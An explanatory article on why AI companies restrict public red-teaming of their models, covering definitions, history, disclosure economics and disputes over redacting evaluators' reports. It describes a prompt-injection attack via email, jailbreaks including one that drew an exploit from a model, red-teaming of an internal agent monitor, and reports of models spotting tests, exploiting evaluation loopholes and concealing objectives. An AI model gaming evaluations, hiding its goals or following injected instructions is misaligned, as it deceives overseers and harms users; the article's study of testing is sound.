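# Why AI companies limit public testing of their models, and how red-teaming is organised

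## What red-teaming is and what it means to open a model to testing

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws before they cause harm. In artificial intelligence, the target is usually a large language model or a product that runs on one, such as a chatbot, and the attack is often just a carefully worded request. AI companies have their own staff red-team their models, and several also invite outside experts. They are more reluctant to allow public testing, in which people the company did not select can test a model and publish what they find. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for a public red-teaming programme, describes broad support for large-scale testing by outsiders but few attempts at it.

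The US government's standards institute, NIST, defines red-teaming in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", often under controlled conditions and together with the developer. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) notes that a 2023 executive order used the same wording. The order counted harmful or discriminatory outputs and possible misuse among the flaws to look for. Independent researchers use the word more widely. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) applies it to outsiders who test a released product with or without the company's consent. A company can therefore truthfully say it supports red-teaming while its rules forbid the independent testing that many researchers include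 in the term.

### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red-teaming comes from Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the later history of the practice. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the method to computers by having independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems and report the weaknesses that needed repair. Other organisations later hired "tiger teams" of specialists for similar work. A red team in computer security works for the organisation it attacks, which authorises the attack and expects a report.

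Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and OpenAI brought in outside testers for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models in a public competition at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The White House co-hosted the competition. Some contestants tried to get a model to give a wrong answer to a maths problem, and others tried to get one to reveal a fake credit card number. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, a commentary from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, pointed out that the term had changed meaning, since security red teams break into systems and these contestants typed prompts. CSET thought the narrower meaning left out real dangers, such as theft of the model or tampering with its training data.

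Researchers still disagree about what "red-teaming" should cover when applied to AI. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of red-teaming in computer security and calls for the two communities to work together. Majumdar and colleagues complain that companies test what they have already built, whereas red-teaming was originally meant to question a plan before anyone built it. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed industry cases and the research literature and found the scope and criteria of red-teaming unsettled. They accepted that companies may use it effectively in private, but thought that presenting it as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater".

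Anyone with an account can test a chatbot by typing a sentence, whereas breaking into a bank's network takes skill and is a crime without authorisation.

### Benchmarks and audits

Red-teaming is one of several ways to examine an AI product. To see how they differ, suppose a chatbot answers questions about children's medicines correctly in English but recommends a dangerous dose when a parent asks in Hausa, a West African language.

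A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Every model is given the same questions, so their scores can be compared. A benchmark would catch the Hausa flaw only if its makers had already thought to include Hausa questions about doses. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's experience, the main difference is that benchmarks measure kinds of harm that people already recognise, while red-teaming takes far more human effort and can find new ones. These discoveries can then be turned into benchmarks. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts that red-teamers had written, used its language model GPT-4 to generate many more like them, and built automated tests from the collection.

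An audit checks a company against a standard or against its own claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An auditor might read the chatbot company's statement that it tests medical answers in every language it supports, ask for the test records, and find none for Hausa. That would be an audit finding even if the auditor saw no bad answers.

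A red-teamer who gets one dangerous answer has proved that a flaw exists, but finding none in a week of testing proves very little. A language model can also respond differently to the same prompt each time, so one success does not show how often that prompt, or a similar one, would succeed again, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note.

### The model and the system around it

An AI model is a trained program that turns an input into an output. An AI system is that model together with the parts that make it usable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot, which a developer makes by adding content filters and a user interface to a general-purpose model. Many systems also have tools, such as web search, and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. Developers train some of the safeguards against harmful help into the model and add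 others, including the filters and monitoring, outside it.

Flaws can also arise from the software around a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message containing hidden instructions, which the assistant follows, showing the user a malicious link. This attack, in which the instructions arrive inside material the AI reads, is called prompt injection. If the same model ran in a plain chat window with no access to a mailbox, the scammer would have no way to send it instructions. In another Microsoft operation, the weakness was an out-of-date video component rather than the model. A team that tests only the model may therefore report problems that the finished product does not have and miss others that it does.

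One model can also be part of many products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, uses Anthropic's Claude as an example. Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, an interface for programmers, or other companies' software. An engineer who receives a complaint that "Claude" gave a bad answer therefore has many possible sources to check.

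In the Hausa case, the fault might lie in the model, or the model might be equally unreliable in both languages, with a filter that catches the wrong doses in English but not in Hausa. A customer sees the same wrong dose either way. Refusals are just as hard to interpret from outside. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues observed that the tester cannot tell whether a filter caught the question, the model declined to answer, or the interface cut the answer off.

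### Before and after release

Testing a model before release lets the company fix flaws before customers encounter them. Red-teamers working on DALL-E found that substitute descriptions, called "visual synonyms", could get sexually explicit images past the system's defences, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deploying it.

Early testers do not have quite the same product that customers will get. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that even a late version, with its filters in place, may lack the policy enforcement and misuse detection that run in the live service. Testers can see the complete set of safeguards at work only after release, when the public is already using the system. Testing before release has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could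 miss a dangerous ability.

Testing after release has its own weakness, because the product keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company adjusts the model or the software around it. A flaw that a researcher documents in March may be gone in April, or may appear somewhere else. Neither stage of testing can replace the other, which is one reason a company's tests before launch do not settle whether outsiders should test afterwards.

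### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

Companies use many names for the ways they give outsiders access to their models, including researcher access programmes, bug bounties, trusted testers and previews. These names give little information about the arrangements, which are easier to distinguish by asking four questions.

1. **Who chooses the testers?** A company that picks them also picks which languages and professions get a look at the model. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI helped with getting into its programmes. Their evidence was informal conversation, but an applicant who hears nothing back has no means of checking.
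2. **Which version of the system do they reach?** The range runs from the public chat window to an internal copy without safeguards, and at the far end to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.
3. **Do they risk a ban or a lawsuit?** Terms of service commonly forbid attempts to draw out harmful answers, and drawing out harmful answers is what a red-teamer does. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules.
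4. **Who decides what the public learns?** Brundage and colleagues found that when developers grant access to non-public information, they usually do it through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

The last question is the hardest to settle, because the company has a real argument for some control. A working jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, is as useful to a criminal as to an engineer. Ahmad and colleagues class such findings as information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do harm, and call for strict control over who sees them. But a company that can withhold a dangerous finding can also withhold one that is only embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell which it has withheld.

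Testing can be open in one respect and restricted in another. The DEF CON contest admitted thousands of people whom the companies had not picked, but they worked on set challenges. *Reality Check* (2025) reserves the phrase "public red teaming" for exercises of this sort, in which members of the public test a system under controlled conditions. Public testing in the wider sense also includes a researcher who tests a model through an ordinary account.

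### What a company withholds when the model is already public

Every customer can already type whatever they like into a deployed model, so it is not obvious what is left for a company to limit.

Researchers still need permission to test a model. In 2024 the Knight First Amendment Institute published a summary of the safe-harbour proposal by some of the researchers who wrote it. They found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited research into flaws, and that only a relatively small group, selected by the companies, had legal authorisation to evaluate models that millions of people were using. They accepted that the terms exist to deter misuse, but objected that the terms are more effective against researchers, whose other work may depend on the same account, than against people who mean harm and ignore them.

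The company also withholds deeper access. A customer cannot turn off a filter to see how the model would answer without it, or keep the model on one version while repeating a test a thousand times.

The company also has information that outside testers lack. It can search its logs to learn whether a wrong dose is a rare error or a daily one. It knows which safeguards are running and what its own staff have already tried, while an outsider may spend weeks rediscovering a known fault. Brundage and colleagues want much more outside scrutiny, but they consider many of the details legitimately confidential and would rather show them to independent auditors under secure conditions than publish them.

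The least visible thing companies withhold is a duty to respond. A customer who reports a dangerous answer may have no claim to a reply or a fix, whereas an invited red team has somebody waiting for its findings. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know which reporting channels existed, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Developers often had two or three separate addresses for different kinds of report. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues think this confusion helps explain why so many jailbreaks end up on social media instead.

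All of this concerns deployed models. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer might use its most dangerous systems only internally, or give versions with fewer guardrails only to certain customers. The public cannot find flaws in those models, even by accident, because it has no access to them.

The Hausa flaw is in a deployed product, so in principle anyone could find it, but they would need to read Hausa and know enough about medicine to see that the dose is wrong. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing of AI systems is in English only. Microsoft's red team also tested one model, Phi-3.5, in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. They found that its safety behaviour carried over surprisingly well from English, but left open whether this holds for languages with less text to train on. Bullwinkel and colleagues found language models unreliable as judges of medical answers and relied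 on human experts instead, so a company can't simply hand the checking to another AI.

In internal testing, an employee finds the flaw if the company employs a Hausa speaker and someone thinks to have that person test questions about children's medicines. In invited red-teaming, a paediatrician from northern Nigeria could find it if the company considered both Hausa and children's medicines when choosing testers. In public testing, any Hausa-speaking nurse, pharmacist or parent could find it, even one who wasn't trying to test the model and just noticed that the dose was too high.

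## Reputation and legal risk: what a company loses when outsiders find flaws

If a company let Hausa-speaking nurses test its chatbot, one of them might find within days that it recommends a dangerous dose, and the company could fix the error before a child took that dose. The nurse might also tell a newspaper, so a company considering public testing has to weigh the risk of bad headlines and lawsuits against the chance to find and fix such flaws. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues feared that AI companies would copy social media platforms, which have restricted outside researchers. They wrote that keeping researchers out can protect a company's reputation and spare it lawsuits while harming the public.

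### The company's calculation

A short formula sets out the decision:

*net gain = trust gained + value of early fixes − programme cost − p(1 − q)R*

The trust gained is the extra business from customers reassured by open testing. Early fixes are valuable because a flaw usually costs less to repair before it causes trouble. The programme costs money for staff, computing and checking reports. *R* is the reputational and legal cost of a damaging finding, *p* is the chance that the testers produce one, and *q* is the chance that the same finding would have become public anyway.

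If the company allows the test, it expects to lose pR. If it refuses, the flaw remains and a customer or journalist may still find it, so the company expects to lose pqR. The test therefore adds only the difference, pR(1 − q), to the expected loss.

In this example with invented figures, a company expects an open test to bring in $2 million worth of trust and $3 million worth of early fixes, and the programme costs $1 million. The company puts the chance of a damaging finding at 0.3 and the cost of one at $20 million. The chance that the flaw would have surfaced without the test is q. If q is 0, the expected loss from a damaging finding is 0.3 × 20 = 6 million dollars. The company's net result is 2 + 3 − 1 − 6 = −2 million dollars, so it declines. If q is 0.5, the expected loss falls to $3 million, so the company gains $1 million and accepts. It breaks even when q is one third.

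This sum leaves out the benefit to users. Suppose that, with q at 0, the test would spare them 4.5 million dollars of expected harm. The company would still refuse the test because it loses 2 million, even though society as a whole would gain 2.5 million. The real gain would probably be larger, because part of R is business that moves to competitors, which is a loss to the company but not to society.

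A company therefore has the least reason to allow testing for flaws that outsiders would not otherwise notice. A jailbreak that an unskilled user can type in English has a high q, so the company loses little by letting official testers find it first. The Hausa flaw has a low q because so few people would notice it. A fault that appears once in several thousand answers also has a low q, because each user who sees it assumes it is a fluke, and only the company can see the pattern in its logs. For a model that the company uses only internally, q is close to zero unless an employee discloses the flaw.

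### How large the loss can be

Share prices are one way to estimate R, and by that measure it seems modest for ordinary software flaws. Anthony Bettini, a researcher at the security firm McAfee, studied Microsoft's share price on Patch Tuesday, the regular day when the company releases fixes for its products. According to TechCentral.ie's *Security disclosures tip the stock market* (2008), he found that the price was routinely lower on those days and attributed much of the dip to press coverage, but the movements were small and short-lived. Dark Reading's *How Much Do Cyberattacks Affect Stock Price?* gives later figures from a researcher named Hernández. Disclosing a vulnerability lowered share prices by an average of 4%, and the affected organisations recovered within a month. For 40% of the businesses, the price did not move at all.

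A 4% share-price fall that reverses within a month costs a company little unless it needs to sell shares that month. But these figures are a poor guide for AI companies. Microsoft announces flaws on Patch Tuesday together with their fixes, while a jailbreak may have no complete fix. An average is also little help in judging the risk of rare disasters, which AI companies have most reason to fear.

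On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials on Thursday, which led the White House to act (Nolan, 2026). At about 5:30 on Friday afternoon, the White House sent Anthropic a letter placing both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Users had lost access to Fable by about ten that night (Axios, 2026), and Anthropic did not restore it until the start of July.

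The flaw itself looks small compared with that response. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes a jailbreak that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit (a way to attack one of them). Anthropic reported that other models it tested could do the same, including its own earlier Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Nolan also lists worries about Chinese access and cyberattacks in general as causes of the shutdown. But the jailbreak does seem to have set things in motion, through a conversation between an executive and officials that controls on what testers publish would not have prevented.

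If fear of such an event doubles the company's estimate of R to 40 million, the test that was worth 1 million at q = 0.5 now loses 2 million. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* said in summary that commentators afterwards expected American companies to become more conservative. That prediction was about releasing models, not testing them. Anthropic's own response, set out in *Redeploying Fable 5*, included working more closely with the US government on testing before release.

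### A flaw on file

When an outsider reports a flaw, the company can less easily claim in court that it did not know about it. Suppose a nurse emails a company to say that its chatbot recommends dangerous doses in Hausa. If a child later falls ill after being given such a dose, the parents' lawyer can point to the dated email and ask who read it and what they did next.

This matters most under the law of negligence, which makes a company pay for harm that it failed to take reasonable care to prevent. What counts as reasonable depends partly on what the company knew or should have known. Once it knows about the wrong dose, it may have a duty to repair the chatbot, warn users or block medical questions in Hausa. A flaw that the company has recorded but not fixed can therefore be worse for it than one nobody found, so a cautious lawyer may prefer fewer tests and fewer written reports. But a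 company that offers medical answers to parents and never checks the doses could still be negligent, because it should have known about the errors.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful and did not know of the risk. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, compared strict liability with negligence in an economic model. Firms that faced negligence claims had reason to withhold unfavourable information, while firms that faced strict liability were indifferent about revealing it. Laws that require companies to test or report would also change the legal motive for silence.

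Outsiders' tests can become legal evidence, most clearly in copyright disputes. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues cited this in 2024 as a sign that the legal threat to researchers was real. They also reported that Midjourney, an image generator company, repeatedly suspended the account of an artist whose tests showed that its model had a "visual plagiarism problem". Meta's licence for its Llama 2 model ended a user's access if the user brought the model's outputs into intellectual property litigation. These cases concern who may gather evidence, so they leave open how a court would treat a company that ignored a warning about its model.

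A company that sells shares has a legal reason to disclose some of its problems. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must submit in the United States before it first sells stock to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warned that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so a company can't count on insurance to cover its worst losses.

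The State of AI, a trade publication, argued that the filing differed from Anthropic's earlier warnings because it carried liability. Talking about danger had carried little risk and had even helped the brand, whereas a prospectus is a legal statement of what management believes could go wrong. That gives the company a reason to be frank with investors, but the warnings Nolan describes concern broad kinds of danger and would not help a parent in Kano decide whether to trust the chatbot about paracetamol.

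### Why silence should give a bad product away

Two economics papers from 1981 give reasons to think that a seller should gain nothing by keeping quiet about a product's quality. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a closed box of up to a hundred apples. The seller knows the number and can stay silent but may not lie. A sensible buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three". The buyer also assumes the lowest number consistent with any vague statement, so the seller does best by giving the exact number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, similarly found that when a salesman can hide facts about a product but can't misreport them, buyers expect that whatever he withholds is unfavourable.

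Economists use the term unravelling for the way one company's disclosure pushes others to disclose too. Suppose three AI companies sell products whose safety is worth 90, 60 and 30 to buyers, who pay according to the safety they expect. If all three companies stay silent, buyers expect the average, which is 60. The company at 90 can get 90 by publishing its test results, so it does. Buyers now expect the two silent companies to average 45, so the company at 60 publishes too. Buyers then know that the remaining silent company is the one at 30.

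If the market for AI worked like this, refusing outside tests would damage a company as much as failing them. The trust term in the company's formula would be large, because it would include all the business the company loses by staying silent.

### Where the argument breaks down

Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, notes for a Stanford course, credits Jovanovic and Verrecchia with showing in the early 1980s that the unravelling stops when publishing has a cost. Suppose each of the three companies must pay 20 to publish its test results. The company at 90 would keep 70, which is more than the average of 60, so it still publishes. The company at 60 would keep only 40, less than the 45 it gets by staying silent, so it doesn't publish, and the company at 30 also gets 45. For an AI company, the cost includes the expense of a credible test and the value of anything competitors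 learn from the results.

Grossman's seller could also make statements that a buyer can check. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Most claims about AI safety resemble the doctor's. A company may report that its model refused 99% of harmful requests, but a buyer can't tell how hard the requests were or which tests the company left out.

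Milgrom saw that omissions were a problem. His main result requires buyers to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also analysed buyers who can take in only a limited number of facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. It is reasonable to worry that companies do the same in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Milgrom's buyers are not fooled, because they assume that the unreported facts are no better than the reported ones, but real customers may be less suspicious. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that even a small fraction of buyers who naively assume that every product is safe reduces a firm's incentive to disclose.

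The third problem is that buyers often can't tell whether a company has evidence to hide. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why managers withhold information that would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. In the version that Smith teaches, some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can pass for one of them.

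Suppose six companies sell products worth 90, 60 or 30, with two companies at each level, and one company in each pair has tested its product. The tested companies at 90 and 60 publish their results. The tested company at 30 stays silent, as do the three that never tested. Buyers can't tell these four apart, so they pay each the average value of the four products, which is 52.5. The tested company at 30 therefore gets 22.5 more than its product is worth, while the tested company at 60 still does better by publishing.

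An untested company doesn't know its own quality and sees 90, 60 and 30 as equally likely. If it does nothing, it gets 52.5. If it allows a public test, it gets 60 on average. If it tests in private, it can publish a 90 or a 60, or withhold a 30 and get 52.5 like the other silent companies, for an average of 67.5. Leaving aside the cost of the tests, the company would rather test in public than not at all, but it would much rather test in private.

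Economists have used this preference to defend private testing. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found what they called a paradox, that a seller will test its product and disclose the result unless the law makes disclosure mandatory. A public test resembles such a law, because the company can't hold back a bad result. Polinsky and Shavell likewise found that firms learn more about their products' risks when they may keep unfavourable findings to themselves, and that society can end up better off.

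The defence is weaker for a deployed chatbot than for most products. In these models only the seller gathers the information, so a seller who doesn't test keeps everyone ignorant, but anyone with an account can test a chatbot. Private testing also helps users only if the company acts on the results. In Fast Company Middle East's *We need a better way to find AI’s dangerous flaws*, three academics pointed out that if an internal red team finds behaviour that would alarm investors and customers, the company can ignore it and hope nobody notices. They accepted secrecy before release but wanted every later finding made public, and they objected that OpenAI required the outside testers in its paid network to sign nondisclosure agreements.

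### Whether embarrassment is enough

One counterargument is that companies face public testing whether they allow it or not. People post jailbreaks on social media for fun, which embarrasses companies that have boasted about their safeguards and prompts their engineers to fix the flaws. The three academics called such posts free labour for the companies. They also cited the case of Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, whose prompts led Microsoft's Bing chatbot to produce messages begging him to leave his wife, a behaviour the company's internal red teams had missed. A company that expects such testing has good reason to look for flaws first.

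Customers add to the pressure because a hospital or a bank can refuse to buy without evidence of safety. A company with good evidence will want to show it, as the company at 90 did. The share-price figures suggest that companies usually survive admitting to a flaw. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, also found that public information can lead managers to disclose more voluntarily. If that holds for AI, leaks and jailbreaks may encourage companies to be more open.

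The formula supports this reply for the flaws it describes. When a flaw is almost sure to surface (q = 0.9), an open test costs the company only 0.6 million in expected losses and leaves it 3.4 million better off. But a private test that produced the same fixes at the same cost would not increase trust in the company or risk bad headlines, so with the same invented figures it would be worth 3 − 1 = 2 million.

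| Chance that the flaw would surface anyway (q) | Open test | Private test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 2 |

The company prefers the open test only when q is above two thirds. That threshold is too low, because a flaw the company repairs quietly may never become public, which saves it a further loss. The risk of embarrassment is a good reason to test, but for most values of q it favours testing privately. Private testing might be enough if insiders found everything outsiders would, but a company with no Hausa speaker on its staff will not find the wrong dose.

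Embarrassment is a poor measure of harm. *Legitimising AI Red-Teaming by Public*, an essay in favour of open jailbreaking, argues for making the results public so that companies would answer for them, but reports difficulty finding good targets. Getting a model to explain how to make bombs or drugs is less embarrassing for the company than it might seem, because it can reply that the information is already online. A generated picture of its chief executive kissing an elephant would be harmless but humiliating. A company that fixed its most embarrassing flaws first would start with the picture, and might neglect a harmful answer in Hausa, which most journalists can't read.

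Customers would have to value proof highly to make up for this. At q = 0, the trust gained from an open test would have to double, from 2 million to 4 million, for the company to break even. A hospital with its own experts might pay such a premium. But a parent using a free chatbot cannot compare two companies' safety tests, and some people harmed by AI, such as the target of a defamatory answer, are not customers.

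One recent case is evidence against the formula. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off. No outsider could have discovered this by testing Claude, so q was presumably very low and the formula would have predicted that Anthropic would stay silent. The formula would also have predicted the bad headline that followed, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Evidently a company can value its reputation for candour enough to accept bad publicity for it. But Anthropic chose the date and wording of the disclosure, which it could not have done if an outside tester had published the same fact.

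In exchange for access, testers can also agree to delay publishing a finding until the company has a repair ready, which reduces the damage. If that halved R to 10 million, the company in the example would gain 1 million from an open test even at q = 0, and the Hausa-speaking nurses would get access. The company would then have to use the delay to fix the dose, and the testers would need the right to publish if it didn't.

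## Competition: delay, trade secrets and what rivals do

If the company accepts that bargain and lets the Hausa-speaking nurses in before launch, a competitor can release its own chatbot while they test and sign up the hospitals that both companies want as customers. A tester who later works for the competitor may bring something learned on the job. Once the nurses publish, the competitor can check its own chatbot for the same wrong dose without having paid for the testing that found it. The company can therefore lose time, secrets and part of its lead, in addition to facing the bad headlines and lawsuits in the cost-benefit formula.

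### Time lost before a release

Outside tests delay a release only if the company waits for the results. Ahmad and colleagues list timing among the considerations when a company chooses between its own staff and outsiders. Starting early can reduce the delay, but they note that findings about an early version can be obsolete once the model has improved or gained new safeguards, and that engineers may have to prepare such a version specially. The most useful results come from testing the version customers will get, which exists only shortly before launch.

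How long testers need depends on what they examine. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, lists two three-week exercises in 2026 on its publications list, *Updates*. In March, a METR employee reported on attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In October, METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times.

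Broader studies take longer. METR spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. About midway through, METR published its pre-release evaluation of a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. If every launch had to wait for a study this thorough, a company that releases several models a year would spend much of the year waiting.

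A company can avoid the wait by releasing the model before outside evaluators review it, but its customers then become part of the test. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own. Customers had already been using the model for weeks. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but acknowledged that it would have been less confident if those weeks of use had not passed without a major incident.

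Testing time at OpenAI seems to have fallen sharply. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts this with the six months allowed for GPT-4 in 2023. According to the sources, as relayed in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Better tools can make a shorter test as good as a longer one, but *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) relays reports that testing had also become less thorough and had fewer resources.

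All three articles rely on the same newspaper report, which drew on accounts from eight people and compared OpenAI's testing at two points in time. The report is decent evidence that competition shortened testing at OpenAI between 2023 and 2025. It can't show whether testing has become even shorter in 2026, or whether other companies have also shortened theirs.

Some people at AI companies may doubt that outside testing is worth the delay. One online commenter recalled asking an employee of a leading AI company about its plans for outside evaluators. The employee replied that outside evaluators were very slow and that the company was far better at drawing out its own models' abilities. This second-hand account is weak evidence of what companies think, but the reasoning is plausible, since employees know the model and have tools that outsiders lack. However, the companies cause some of the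 slowness. A participant in an early METR evaluation at Anthropic recalled struggling to keep the model available while engineers rebuilt the systems around it.

### What testers could take to a rival

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks, who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They described a fear that evaluators working inside the companies would take proprietary information to rivals.

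The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. Either precaution would make a leak less likely, but employees might speak less frankly to an evaluator while a colleague watched, and an evaluator limited to one company would find it harder to compare that company with others.

The companies' answers partly confirm the report. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, writes that Anthropic objected that the account did not fit all of its work. Evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but Anthropic keeps the right to approve reports from new firms until they have learned how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but it usually removes secret details and lets evaluators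 disclose that it made large cuts. According to Reuters' sources, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have advanced, and a week later it announced an arrangement under which METR publishes its own assessments.

Testers who see more can leak more. A nurse who types questions into the public chatbot learns little beyond what any customer could. An evaluator with an employee's access may learn how the company trains its models and how much computing power it uses. Protecting trade secrets is therefore a poor reason to keep the public from testing a deployed model, but a much better reason to set conditions for testers who work inside the company.

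Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for secrecy: some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. A company that has spent years developing a training method loses much of its advantage if rivals can read about it in an evaluator's report. A less careful developer could also use a leaked method to build a dangerous model sooner, leaving everyone else less time to prepare.

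Evaluators have accepted part of this case. In its March review, METR compared the full version of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 with the public one. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, labelling four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR judged that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. The removed passages also did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

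### When the secret is the evidence

A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. The overlap was small in March but large by November. METR stated its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The overlap was larger in this study because METR was asking how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that was due to AI, and the evidence on those questions consists largely of facts a rival would like to have. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

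Readers have to trust a very uncertain estimate. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it. METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

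The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report left out the company's doubt about how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the private version. The public version said that AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Knowing about Anthropic's doubt would hardly have helped a rival build anything faster,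 but anyone judging the risk would have wanted to know about it.

The dispute has since reached the British parliament, where Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White repeated that the material could speed up other developers, but conceded that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

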